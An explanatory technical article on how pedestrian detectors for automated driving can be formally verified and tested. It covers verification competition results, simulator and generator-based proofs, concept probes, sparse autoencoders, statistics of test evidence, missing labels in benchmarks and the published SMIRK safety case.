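One set of problems uses a simplified version of YOLOv2, an object detector. The network takes an image of 52 by 52 pixels, and a much smaller network replaces its backbone, the part that computes features. It divides the image into 13 by 13 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 845 boxes in total. The property to prove is that, for every change to the image within a set limit, at least one box still predicts the same object with a confidence above a set threshold. There were 72 such properties:

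| Tool | Properties proved |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 66 |
| Vibecheck | 64 |
| NeuralSAT | 64 |
| PyRAT | 50 |
| SuperSimple | 8 |

No tool found a counterexample to any of them. The last row roughly shows how much branch-and-bound contributes, because SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that propagates bounds without splitting the problem into cases. It also ran without a graphics processor, which may account for some of the difference.

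These are proofs about a detector, but one far smaller than a car would use. Its input has 8,112 numbers, while a frame of 1,000 by 600 pixels has about 220 times as many. If a 52-pixel-high image covers 35 degrees vertically, a person 1.7 metres tall and 40 metres away is between three and four pixels high.

The property is also weaker than requiring that the detector still work. It allows any number of false detections elsewhere in the image. It applies to the network's raw output, so non-maximum suppression might discard the correct box and keep a worse one with a higher score.

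Whether a verifier can prove a property depends heavily on how large a change the property allows and on how developers trained the network, as well as on the network's size. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, for changes that affected anything from one pixel to the whole image. For three much smaller networks that recognise traffic signs, it proved none of the 45 properties and found counterexamples to 36.

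Training a network for provable robustness can make proofs easier but reduce accuracy. The competition included networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. One of them classified 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it would still classify 66 percent correctly if each pixel value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57 and 35 percent.

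A proof from one of these tools also depends on the tool being correct. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition does not yet require proofs that another program could check. In the main part of the competition, the organisers recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which its team wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had no such answers and came second overall.

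Rounding is another source of error. Many tools assume exact real arithmetic, but the processor that runs the network rounds every result. This could matter if a proof shows that a score stays only just above its threshold, but not if the margin is as wide as the 0.2 in the first example.

### The simulator's pedestrian

A region around one photograph does not contain the same person two metres to the left. To cover such changes, Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose making a simulator part of the proof, an approach they call CAMUS. The simulator g turns a list of settings s, such as the number and positions of pedestrians and the weather, into an image g(s). The perception network p has to recover the settings from the image:

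for every s in S: ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

S is the set of all settings that the simulator accepts, and ε is now the largest acceptable error in the recovered settings. Engineers can leave out irrelevant settings, such as decorative details, and require the detector to recover only the number and positions of pedestrians. They no longer need a rule for identifying pedestrians from pixels, because the settings already include this information and a pedestrian is whatever the simulator draws when someone adds one to the scene.

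The formula still needs exclusions. If a van completely hides a pedestrian, the image is the same as it would be without the pedestrian, so no network could recover the correct number. Engineers would have to restrict S to scenes in which enough of each person is visible, and decide how much is enough.

A larger problem is that the proof needs a mathematical description of the simulator, and a realistic simulator may have millions of settings. Girard-Satabin and colleagues left this to future work. Their experiment uses small black-and-white images in which each white pixel is an obstacle, and the network has to raise an alarm if any obstacle is in the lower half. Obstacles in these images already have an exact definition, so the experiment does not test the main idea. The researchers report a successful proof in the abstract but defer the results to a later version of the paper.

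### A learned image generator

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, avoid having to describe a simulator by training a second network to imitate one. Their task was to estimate a car's distance from a lane marking. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 10,000 images from a driving simulator, each with the car's distance from the line and its angle to it, and reduced them to 16 by 16 pixels in black and white.
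2. They trained a generator network to draw the image for any given distance and angle.
3. They connected the generator to the network that estimates distance, so that the combined network takes a distance and an angle as input and returns an estimated distance.
4. They divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells, and had a verification tool check whether the estimate was within 0.25 metres of the true distance everywhere in each cell.

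The tool proved the property for 218 cells (55 percent), found counterexamples in 56 and could not decide the other 126. This took 208 hours, although the network that estimates distance had only one hidden layer of 64 units.

The combined network has two inputs instead of 256 pixel values, which makes the search easier. A counterexample is also more informative than an altered photograph, because it is a distance and an angle at which the estimate is wrong. Most failures occurred close to the line at negative angles, or almost 3 metres away at positive angles.

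In a second experiment, some of the lines had a gap of varying width. The generator learned to represent the gap with an extra input that nobody had defined. Even with a tolerance of 0.5 metres, the tool verified only 37 percent of the cells and found counterexamples in almost as many.

The 2026 competition included a similar problem, with generated images of a vehicle ahead, up to 64 by 64 pixels. A network had to estimate the distance to the vehicle for every distance and background variation within narrow ranges. The two best tools each proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12, within a total time limit of six hours. The tools have improved since 2020, but the images are still very small.

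All these results hold only for images that the generator can produce. Serrano and colleagues' generated images scored 0.823 against the originals on a standard measure of similarity, where identical images score 1. If the generator never produces a worn line, the proof does not apply to worn lines. A proof about pedestrians would likewise not apply to any posture or wheelchair missing from the generator's training images.

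### When the camera moves

For flat objects, such as road signs and runways, geometry can replace both the simulator and the generator. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, start from a formula that gives the new position of every point in an image when the camera moves or turns. For a camera turning sideways by an angle θ, a point at the centre of the image moves by

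f × tan θ

where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one degree moves the point by 17 pixels.

A limit on pixel values is a poor way to describe such a change. At the edge of a dark coat, a shift of 17 pixels can turn a dark pixel bright, so ε would have to be very large. The region would then also contain many images that no camera movement could produce, and a proof would almost certainly fail. Durand and colleagues instead calculate upper and lower bounds on each pixel's value as a function of the angle. They sample the value at several angles and use a limit on how fast it can change to ensure the bounds also hold between those angles. A verification tool then checks the network for all images within these bounds.

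Few networks passed. The researchers could not certify any image for the competition's traffic sign networks for turns of up to 5 degrees and movements of up to 1 metre, though in 178 cases the tool ran out of time. They also tested a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot choose whether to continue an approach. It passed for 16 percent of the test images when the camera could move by 10 centimetres, and for 1 percent when the camera could turn by 1 degree.

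The size of the movement matters in another problem set from the 2026 competition. Four tools each proved 93 of 100 properties of networks that recognise indoor objects from a moving camera, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

The formula for flat objects does not fit a pedestrian when the camera changes position, because the person then covers a different part of the background. It does fit if the camera only turns on the spot, as Durand and colleagues point out for scenes that are not flat. In principle, engineers could use the method to prove that a detector still finds a particular pedestrian with the camera mounted one degree off, but the published tests do not include pedestrians.

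### A small region, completely covered

None of these proofs establishes that a detector can find pedestrians in general. A proof about pixels covers only near-copies of one image, and a proof about scenes covers people only as a simulator or generator renders them. Like prediction-preservation, robustness alone does not imply a correct answer, because a program that reports a pedestrian everywhere satisfies f(x) = f(x₀) for every image. The share of images with a proof, such as 66 out of 72, is a test result, and applying it to other images requires assuming that the tested images are representative.

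The argument for such proofs is that they cover every image in the region. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the result as a certificate covering any input in a declared set, rather than a score on a test set. If a detector failed on one in a billion of the images in a region, a million random tests would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure. A successful proof would show that the region contains no failures.

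Whether rare failures matter depends on how they could arise. If only random sensor noise can cause them, a failure rate of one in a billion may be acceptable, and random tests can already show that failures are rare. But an attacker can search for the one image that makes the detector fail. And a badly mounted camera distorts every frame in the same way, so the detector may keep missing the same person until the car hits them.

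Proofs are therefore most useful when the region matches a real hazard with a known limit. If a camera mount can turn by at most one degree, a proof for that range rules out the turn as a cause of missed pedestrians in the images examined. A limit of one or two steps per pixel value seldom corresponds to anything on a road. Thresholds based on human eyesight would be easier to justify, but they allow much larger changes than most current proofs cover.

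*VerifIoU* does not specify the distance at which a detection should be stable, or the overlap required. For an emergency brake, the distance can come from the braking calculation, which gave 21 metres at 50 km/h. Proofs over simulated scenes also require someone to compare the simulator's pedestrians with real ones. Some researchers avoid the simulator by stating properties in terms of concepts that the network represents, but then they have to show that those concepts match the human ones.

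## Can a network be checked against concepts it represents internally?

Engineers can train a small program, called a probe, to estimate from a network's internal activity whether an image contains a concept simpler than the object category, such as a wheel or a leg. They can then write rules using these concepts, such as requiring the detector to report a person wherever the probe finds a leg. People can read these rules and check them by computer. Such checks have exposed real errors. However, a probe may respond to something that often appears with legs instead of to the legs themselves, and a detector that obeys the rule can still miss people when the probe finds no leg.

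### Finding a concept in the activations

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers z by weights v, adds a constant b, and reports the concept if

v · z + b > 0

Suppose a layer has three activations, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, and the weights for "leg" are 2, −1 and 0, with a constant of −1. The score is 1.8 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.6, which is positive, so the probe reports a leg. The weights also define a direction, v = (2, −1, 0), and moving the activations along v raises the score.

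Training a probe requires images labelled as having or lacking the concept, sometimes as few as 50 of each, but it leaves the network unchanged. A simpler method subtracts the network's average activations on images without the concept from its average activations on images with it.

### If it is a truck, it should have wheels

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, present a language for writing rules over concepts, called Con_spec. Their main example is

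predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears

If the network classifies an image as a truck, the concept "wheels" must be more strongly present than "ears". The language can also express rules in the other direction. For example, an image with metal and wheels but no ears must be classified as a truck or a car.

Instead of training a probe for each concept, the researchers used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Like the encoder in SAM 3, CLIP turns images and text into vectors that a program can compare. The vector for "metallic" is the average of the vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". A learned function converts the activations of the network under test into CLIP's vector space. The strength of a concept is the cosine similarity between the converted activations and the concept's vector. The rule holds if, for example, the similarity is 0.26 for wheels and 0.18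 for ears. The method reduces labelling but relies on CLIP's associations, and Peirone (2026) notes in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* that it is unclear whether such models represent an image as a person would describe it.

The tested network, ResNet18, correctly classified 96.7 percent of test images from RIVAL10, a dataset of 26,000 photographs in ten classes. The dataset's labels cover 18 attributes, of which six are typical of trucks and twelve are not. Pairing each typical attribute with each of the other twelve gives 72 rules for trucks. Most of these rules usually held on real test images, except those involving "text".

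For the proofs, Mangal and colleagues kept only rules that held for over 95 percent of training images. They analysed only the network's last layer, which turns 512 activations into ten class scores. They recorded the lowest and highest value of each activation among the images classified as trucks. Within the box defined by these ranges, a solver searched for a combination of activations that the last layer would classify as a truck but that broke the rule. The search took seconds because the arithmetic is linear.

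In these boxes, the solver found small violations of "rectangular > patterned" and large violations of "wheels > colored-eyes". One reason is that a box allows every combination of the 512 values, including many that no photograph would produce. Mangal and colleagues then divided the trucks and cars into 21 smaller boxes, where the violations were smaller. Every rule held in three of these boxes, but each of the three contained only a single point. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, similar to those covered by proofs about near-copies of one image.

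Even a complete proof of the truck rule would not show whether the network misses trucks, because the rule applies only when the network predicts one. A similar rule for pedestrians might be "legs > wheels". A detector that never reported a pedestrian would satisfy this rule, and correctly reporting a wheelchair user might violate it.

### From proof to debugging

Several of the same researchers later used the concepts to look for errors instead of proving their absence. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) compare all pairs of the 18 concepts for a new image and check whether the pattern of results is more typical of correctly or wrongly classified images. This identified errors with about 80 percent accuracy.

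At that accuracy, the check would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If a classifier is right on 967 of 1,000 images, and the check is 80 percent accurate for both right and wrong answers, the check flags 26 of the 33 errors and 193 correct answers, so only about one alarm in eight is justified.

Hu and colleagues also try to locate the fault. If CLIP classifies an image correctly from the pixels but wrongly from the network's converted activations, they blame the network's earlier layers. Mangal and colleagues had found a case like this, in which ResNet18 classified an aeroplane as a ship and CLIP did the same from the converted activations. They took it as evidence that the conversion was imperfect. The disagreement alone can't show which explanation is right. Hu and colleagues assume that the conversion is of high quality.

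### Describing the inputs that a proof covers

A probe can also supply the condition P that nobody can write in terms of pixels. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a network from Audi that takes a camera image and outputs the next point the car should drive to and the car's orientation there. They wanted to prove that the network's output would never steer the car far to the left when the road bends right.

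Researchers labelled images by whether the road bent right and trained a small network to detect the bend from the driving network's activations near its output. They recorded the range of these activations on training images from a stretch of German motorway. A verification tool then searched this range for values at which the small network detected a right-hand bend and the driving network steered far left. It found none, so this combination cannot occur as long as the activations stay within the range, which a program in the car can check. The researchers could not prove the stronger property that the driving network never outputs a straight course in a right-hand bend.

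The proof does not cover bends that the small network fails to recognise. Cheng and colleagues use γ for the probability of such an input and state their guarantee with probability 1 − γ. But γ is a share of all inputs, so it can be tiny for a rare condition even if the small network often misses that condition. Suppose one frame in 1,000 contains a wheelchair user and the small network misses half of them. Then γ is 0.05 percent and the guarantee is 99.95 percent, although the proof covers only half of the frames with wheelchair users.

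Some concepts could not be found. For traffic in the adjacent lanes, the small network did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that layers near the output discard information that the output does not need. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a concept is available at the layer where a proof is feasible.

### Patterns of active neurons

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) describes a category by a pattern of neuron activity, without using named concepts. A neuron is active if its value is positive. The pattern records which neurons are nearly always active, and which are nearly always inactive, for the category's training images. With a threshold δ of 0.99, "nearly always" means for at least 99 percent of these images.

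In a toy example with six neurons, eight of the ten points in a category produce the states + − − + − + and the other two produce + + − + − +. Only the second neuron varies, so the pattern is + * − + − +, where * allows either state.

The researchers tested the idea on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. For the digit 1 and a δ of 0.99, they proved that the network classifies as a 1 every possible image that has the pattern. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84 percent) have the pattern, and no test image of another digit does. Proofs about small changes to training images would have covered none of these test images, because even two images of the same digit differ by more than those proofs allow.

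Choosing the threshold δ involves a trade-off. With a δ of 1, the pattern includes fewer neurons and fits 1,124 of the test images, but it also fits eight images of other digits. With a δ of 0.9, it fits only 126. The method was weaker on small colour photographs. The researchers had to combine the patterns with limits on pixel changes, and at the largest limit they could verify three of seven images, each against only one wrong category.

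The pattern is better described as a definition of what this network classifies as a 1 than as the "machine-checkable definition of digit 1" that Geng and colleagues suggest it could be. The proof covers every image with the pattern, including any that look like static to a person, but doesn't show that those images contain a 1. It also leaves out the 16 percent of real 1s that lack the pattern. A similar pattern for pedestrians would be least likely to fit people who look unlike most of the training examples, such as someone lying in the road.

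### A leg without a person

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, checked the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. This rule is directly relevant to missed pedestrians. They attached probes for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles to two object detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. Each probe scores every position in the image between 0 and 1.

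Because the scores are graded, the researchers use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. If a is the score for a body part and b the score for a person at the same position, one version of the rule has the truth value

1 − a + a × b

If the leg and person scores are both 0.9, the value is 0.91. If the leg score stays at 0.9 but the person score is only 0.1, the value falls to 0.19 and the monitor raises an alarm. The check doesn't require labels at this stage, so it can run while the car is driving.

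The researchers tested whether the monitor's alarms identified images in which the detector had missed a large enough part of a person. For EfficientDet, the monitor caught at least 98 percent of these images at one setting, and at least 60 percent of its alarms were correct. But the published scores suggest that roughly 60 percent of all the images contained such a miss, in which case a monitor that always raised an alarm would do about as well. At a stricter setting, 95 percent of alarms were correct, but the monitor caught only about a tenth of the images with such a miss.

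One can cover all settings by measuring the probability that a faulty image gets a higher alarm score than a sound one. With fuzzy logic, this was 0.70 for EfficientDet and 0.63 for Mask R-CNN, where guessing would give 0.5. Yes-or-no logic did almost as well, with 0.67 and 0.62.

The method was more useful for finding patterns in the errors. Schwalbe and colleagues looked at the images with the worst scores and found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, and that Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. Developers can add training images for such cases.

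The formula also shows how a detector can satisfy the rule and still miss someone. If a is 0, the truth value is 1 whatever the person score. The probes read the detector's own activations, so if someone in a dark coat stands against a dark wall and the activations contain no trace of a limb, the detector reports nobody and still satisfies the rule. Despite their many misses, both detectors scored above 0.97 for consistency when averaged over all positions in the test images, because most positions contain neither a limb nor a person.

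To find false detections, Schwalbe and colleagues also tested the reverse rule, that every reported person should have a body part. They warn that rules based on typical anatomy can lead to unfair safety guarantees. A rule that expects two legs, for instance, would be wrong for some people.

### What does the probe respond to?

All these checks assume that a probe for legs responds to legs. The usual evidence is its accuracy on new images, but Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show that accuracy is a poor guide. They worked with ResNet50, a common image classifier, and proceeded as follows, with "horse" as an example:

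1. They trained a normal probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. They collected 50 images without horses that the probe wrongly classified as containing one.
3. They trained a second probe to tell these false alarms from other images without horses.
4. They tested both probes on new images with and without horses.

The second probe's training data contained no horses, so it could learn only what tends to accompany or resemble them. Over 148 concepts, such probes were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the normal ones and 50 percent for guessing. The two probes for a concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the normal probes for "sink" and "toilet". Much of a normal probe's accuracy therefore seems to come from correlates of the concept. A leg probe might rely partly on pavements, and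 could then fail for someone crossing a motorway.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend testing probes on hard examples and altered images, and checking whether they respond where the concept appears. Schwalbe and colleagues had already checked location in Mask R-CNN. The overlap between the probes' output and the labelled body parts ranged from 0.44 for eyes to 0.18 for wrists, where 1 is perfect. Mangal and colleagues' test was weaker because it checked only whether rules such as "wheels > ears" held for pictures of trucks. Those rules would also hold if the "wheels" vector responded to roads.

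A more direct test is to change something other than the concept and see whether the probe's score changes. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) applies this idea to language models, for instance by checking whether a probe for opinions about a restaurant's service also reacts to opinions about its food. For a leg probe, engineers could compare the scores for the same person on grass and on pavement.

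An accurate probe does not establish that the network uses the concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that activations may carry information that plays no part in the output. To test whether the network uses a concept, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports such a test for six colours in three models. Directions calculated from averages consistently worked better than those from trained probes, so the method used to find a concept affects whether it passes the test.

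### Features that nobody named in advance

A sparse autoencoder can be used to look for concepts in a network without a predefined list. It learns to reconstruct the network's activations from a large set of features, using only a few for each image. People then try to name each feature by looking at the images that activate it most. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this method to an aircraft classifier and tested selected features by blurring parts of the image and suppressing the features. Several matched recognisable parts of aircraft, but the method also produced features with more than one meaning.

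*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to end-to-end driving models, which have no list of objects to inspect. One model scores possible paths separately for collisions, traffic lights and other criteria. The analysis showed that a feature that responds to a car ahead also influenced the traffic light score. The model had learned a correlate in place of the light itself, probably because cars often line up at lights.

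They also switched off three features that seemed harmful. The overall driving score rose from 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.52 for the original model without the autoencoder, although the car made less progress along its route. This is good evidence that the features affect driving. It does not confirm any interpretation of the features, because the researchers chose them by their influence on the scores and did not need to know what they represented.

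In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (November 2026) measured how well single features correspond to objects. They studied three driving models that also predict how a scene will develop, and compared features with the labelled positions of cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights. They used the F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false detections and is 1 for a perfect match. The best method averaged 0.35. It scored 0.67 for roads, so the other three categories averaged about 0.24. Methods that reconstructed the models' activations more accurately did not always find more meaningful features.

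Tao and colleagues also prevented two simulated collisions by changing features linked to cars and roads. They selected both scenes, and the changes were 2.5 and 10 times as large as the activations they altered, so these results do not show that small corrections would work in general. The four categories did not include pedestrians.

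## How much can testing establish, and how does a safety case use the results?

Most of the evidence about a pedestrian detector comes from running it on labelled data and counting its errors. Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in all of 3,000 independent trials. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^3000

which is 5 percent when p is 0.1 percent. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 would therefore pass this test only one time in 20, and a worse detector would pass less often. Engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most about 0.1 percent. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a miss give an upper limit of 3 ÷ n, so a limit of one in a million takes three million trials.

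A single miss in the 3,000 trials raises the limit to 0.16 percent, and the team would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 0.1 percent. If the engineers retrain the network to correct the miss, they have a new detector, and the trials of the old one no longer count directly.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the situations in which the car will be used, and that the records of whether a pedestrian was present are correct.

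### Why frames are not independent trials

At ten frames per second, 3,000 frames are five minutes of video. Suppose they show 30 encounters with pedestrians, each lasting ten seconds. A detector that finds or misses a person in one frame will usually do the same in the next. If its result is the same in all 100 frames of each encounter, the test has only 30 trials, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 9.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

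Real data lie between these extremes. If each encounter has m frames and the correlation between the results of any two of them is ρ, then n frames are worth roughly

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent trials. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 frames are worth about 275 trials, and the limit is 1.1 percent. A test without any misses provides no information about ρ, so the cautious choice is to count encounters.

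*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) shows how strongly misses cluster. SMIRK is a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. Its detector missed 0.14 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres. If these misses had been independent, about one in 50,000 five-frame sequences would have contained two or more. In fact, one in 760 did, about 70 times as many.

Near-identical frames can also spoil a test if a video's frames are split between the training and test sets, because the detector is then tested on scenes almost the same as those it was trained on. Borg and colleagues kept all the frames of each video in the same set when they divided their development images into training and validation sets.

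### People missing from the ground truth

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, published in September, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled images from four widely used datasets: Cityscapes and KITTI, which show street scenes, and COCO and Pascal VOC, which show everyday ones. Their annotators worked in three stages:

1. They marked every object that might belong to a category with a point. Over three rounds, they saw the existing points and added any that were missing.
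2. They drew a box around the object at each point.
3. At least 11 annotators chose a category for each box or answered "can't solve". The shares of their answers became the object's label, and doubtful cases went to 11 more.

If only objects on which more than half of the answers agreed are counted, the number of labelled objects rose by 5.1 percent for Cityscapes, 8.6 percent for Pascal VOC, 40 percent for COCO and 60 percent for KITTI. Experts then searched a sample of images for objects that were still unlabelled. In that sample, the original labels had left out 11.1 percent of the visible objects in Cityscapes and 41.5 percent in KITTI, while the new labels left out 3.8 percent in Cityscapes and 11.6 percent in KITTI.

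Penquitt and colleagues counted objects as missing from KITTI's labels even in areas that its creators had marked "don't care" because they contained unlabelled objects. Many of the other missing objects are tiny. Among objects at least 40 pixels high with a label probability of at least 80 percent, missing labels fall from 57.4 to 2.4 percent of the original number of labels in KITTI, but only from 8.4 to 3.6 percent in Cityscapes.

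Unlabelled people can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a test set shows 1,000 people, of whom 111 are unlabelled, as they would be if the Cityscapes rate applied to people. The detector finds 95 percent of the 889 labelled people but only half of the unlabelled ones, who are smaller or partly hidden:

- labelled people found: 0.95 × 889 = 845
- unlabelled people found: 0.5 × 111 = 55 or 56

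The measured recall is 95 percent, but the detector found only 900 of the 1,000 people, so its true recall is 90 percent and its true miss rate is twice the measured one. More trials would not reveal the error, because they would only narrow the confidence interval around 95 percent.

The scorer also records a false detection for each of the 55 unlabelled people whom the detector found. Without any other false detections, the measured precision would be 94 percent when it should be 100. If engineers raised the confidence threshold to remove these supposed errors, the system would discard correct detections of real people.

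Penquitt and colleagues measured the effect on six detectors. On KITTI, the average precision of RT-DETR, which had been trained on the original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its apparent false detections were real objects, and it moved from fourth place to first. The researchers' conclusion that the ranking of detectors stays largely stable therefore holds for COCO but not for KITTI.

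Correcting labels is labor-intensive. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, an earlier study limited to the pedestrians in KITTI, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) found that at least 18 percent of the labels were missing or inaccurate. Their most careful procedure took about 104 seconds of annotators' time to draw each box and 125 seconds to establish whether it contained a pedestrian. For the second step, they asked separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, then multiplied the probabilities of "human" and "standing or walking".

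Software can suggest possible label errors by comparing a detector's output with the existing labels, but even the best method missed up to 66 percent of the errors in the 2025 study. In the 2026 study, listing the detector's unmatched boxes in order of confidence worked better than three specialised methods. At its best setting on Cityscapes, it found 44 percent of the label errors, and 28 percent of its suggestions were correct. Such a list cannot include people whom both the annotators and the detector overlooked, and these people do the most to make the measured miss rate too low.

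### Sorting the errors

Even with perfect labels, an average score over all pedestrians may mostly reflect performance on people who are in no danger. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) divides the pedestrians in CityPersons, a dataset of Cityscapes images, into five groups. Three contain people hidden by objects, by other people or by both. The other two contain clearly visible people, split into foreground and background at the braking distance of a car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery road. That distance is 22 metres, at which a person 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels high in the image.

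Only 348 of the 2,549 people were in the foreground, while 1,269 were in the background. The researchers also sorted false detections into three types:

- scale errors, in which the box is centred on a person but has the wrong size
- localisation errors, in which the box partly overlaps a person
- ghost detections, which have nothing to do with any person.

Under the usual rule, a box of the right size that is off by half a person's width counts as a false detection, just like a box around a signpost. Feifel and colleagues count the misplaced box as a localisation error, which is less likely than a box around a signpost to make a car brake unnecessarily.

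The table gives average results for four detector designs, each trained 11 times, on two scores. Both scores are miss rates averaged over several confidence thresholds, so lower is better. The first covers the benchmark's usual pedestrians and counts all false detections, while the second covers only the foreground and counts only ghosts.

| Design | Usual score | Foreground score |
|---|---|---|
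| BGC-HRNet | 9.1 | 1.6 |
| MDLA-UP | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| CSP-ResNet | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| FPN-ResNet | 11.6 | 1.9 |

MDLA-UP drops from second place to last, and FPN-ResNet rises from last to second, where its uncertainty range overlaps the winner's. A company that chose its detector by the usual score could pick one that is worse at finding people directly in front of the car. These designs date from 2022 or earlier, but the problem with the usual score does not depend on their age.

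Feifel and colleagues also looked for the highest confidence threshold at which each detector missed the fewest foreground pedestrians. Seven of the 44 detectors missed at least one even at a threshold of 0.01. The others could find all 348, but they also produced many ghost detections. The best of them produced 0.48 per image, or about five per second at ten frames per second, and a tracker would have to filter these out.

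Finding all 348 people would support an upper bound of 0.9 percent on the miss rate in a fresh test with independent trials, but the evidence here is weaker because the researchers chose the threshold using the same 348 people. The foreground group also leaves out some of the people an emergency brake most needs to detect. Someone half hidden by a parked car is in one of the occlusion groups, however close they are. A child 1.1 metres tall is at least 190 pixels high only within 14 metres, so at 20 metres they count as background.

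### Testing by condition

Engineers can also report results separately for slices, which are subsets of the test data that share a condition such as night, occlusion or small figures. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026), an August paper from Volkswagen's software company Cariad, proposes using slices to decide which images to examine more closely. A language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, suggested risky conditions, and Hüger reviewed the list and kept six. Each slice's weight rises with the harm a miss could do, how common the condition is, how hard it makes detection, and how likely good average results are to hide the problem. An image's score is the sum of the weights of its slices, so an image with a person close to a vehicle (0.23), a small figure (0.15) and a crowd (0.08) scores 0.46.

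Hüger applied this method to a small general-purpose detector and 1,000 images from a driving dataset. Among 200 images chosen at random, 34 percent belonged to a risky slice and contained a missed pedestrian, compared with 98.5 percent of the 200 images with the highest scores.

Much of this increase follows from the definition of success. A missed pedestrian counts only if the image belongs to one of the slices, and 634 of the 1,000 images belong to none, so a random sample could be expected to reach about 37 percent at most, and it reached 34. Nearly every image in a risky slice contained a miss, whether it was selected or drawn at random. The detector's miss rate was lower on the selected images (87.3 percent) than on the random ones (95.5 percent). Hüger says the results measure how productive an audit is, not how robust the detector is.

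Three of the slices also rely on the detector's own output. An image counts as showing a small pedestrian only if the detector has drawn a small box around somebody. If it misses everyone in the image, the image cannot qualify for this slice because of them. Hüger acknowledges the problem, which developers could reduce by using human labels or another sensor to choose the slices.

The best part of the proposal is its rule that a team must report any slice with too few examples. Only two of the 1,000 images were taken at night. Even if each had shown one pedestrian and the detector had found both, the upper limit on its miss rate at night would be 78 percent. A good overall score on these images would therefore be almost no evidence that the detector works in the dark, where about three quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen.

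Developers can collect more night images, but there are soon too many combinations of conditions to test. Six conditions that are each present or absent give 64 combinations. Testing each combination with 3,000 independent encounters would take 192,000 encounters, and would still cover only the conditions that somebody had thought to list.

### SMIRK, a complete safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Test results can be part of that evidence, but they are not enough on their own, because the case must also argue that the tests were relevant, the data adequate and the limits strict enough. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, but Borg and colleagues published the whole case for SMIRK's pedestrian recognition component, along with the software and 185 gigabytes of data.

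They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine learning component is safe. It has six stages, each of which ends with its own argument:

1. Define the component's role in the system and the scope of the safety case.
2. Translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component.
3. Specify and collect the data, and justify them.
4. Train the model and check it on internal test data.
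5. Verify it on data that played no part in development.
6. Install it in the system and test the whole.

The stages require 34 documents or other items of evidence. For example, a claim that the detector works for children needs a requirement that mentions them, data that include them and test results for them.

When SMIRK's radar finds an object the car will hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects impossible cases such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if every check passes.

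The system's main requirement is to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A hazard analysis found that missing a pedestrian and braking falsely can both kill, but that the driver may still be able to brake for a missed pedestrian and cannot prevent false braking. This difference helps to explain why the requirements allow the component to miss 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres but to make false detections in only 0.1 percent of images.

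Borg and colleagues took the figure of 93 percent for detection within 80 metres from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked that it worked for SMIRK. So they did not derive it from an acceptable number of deaths or injuries.

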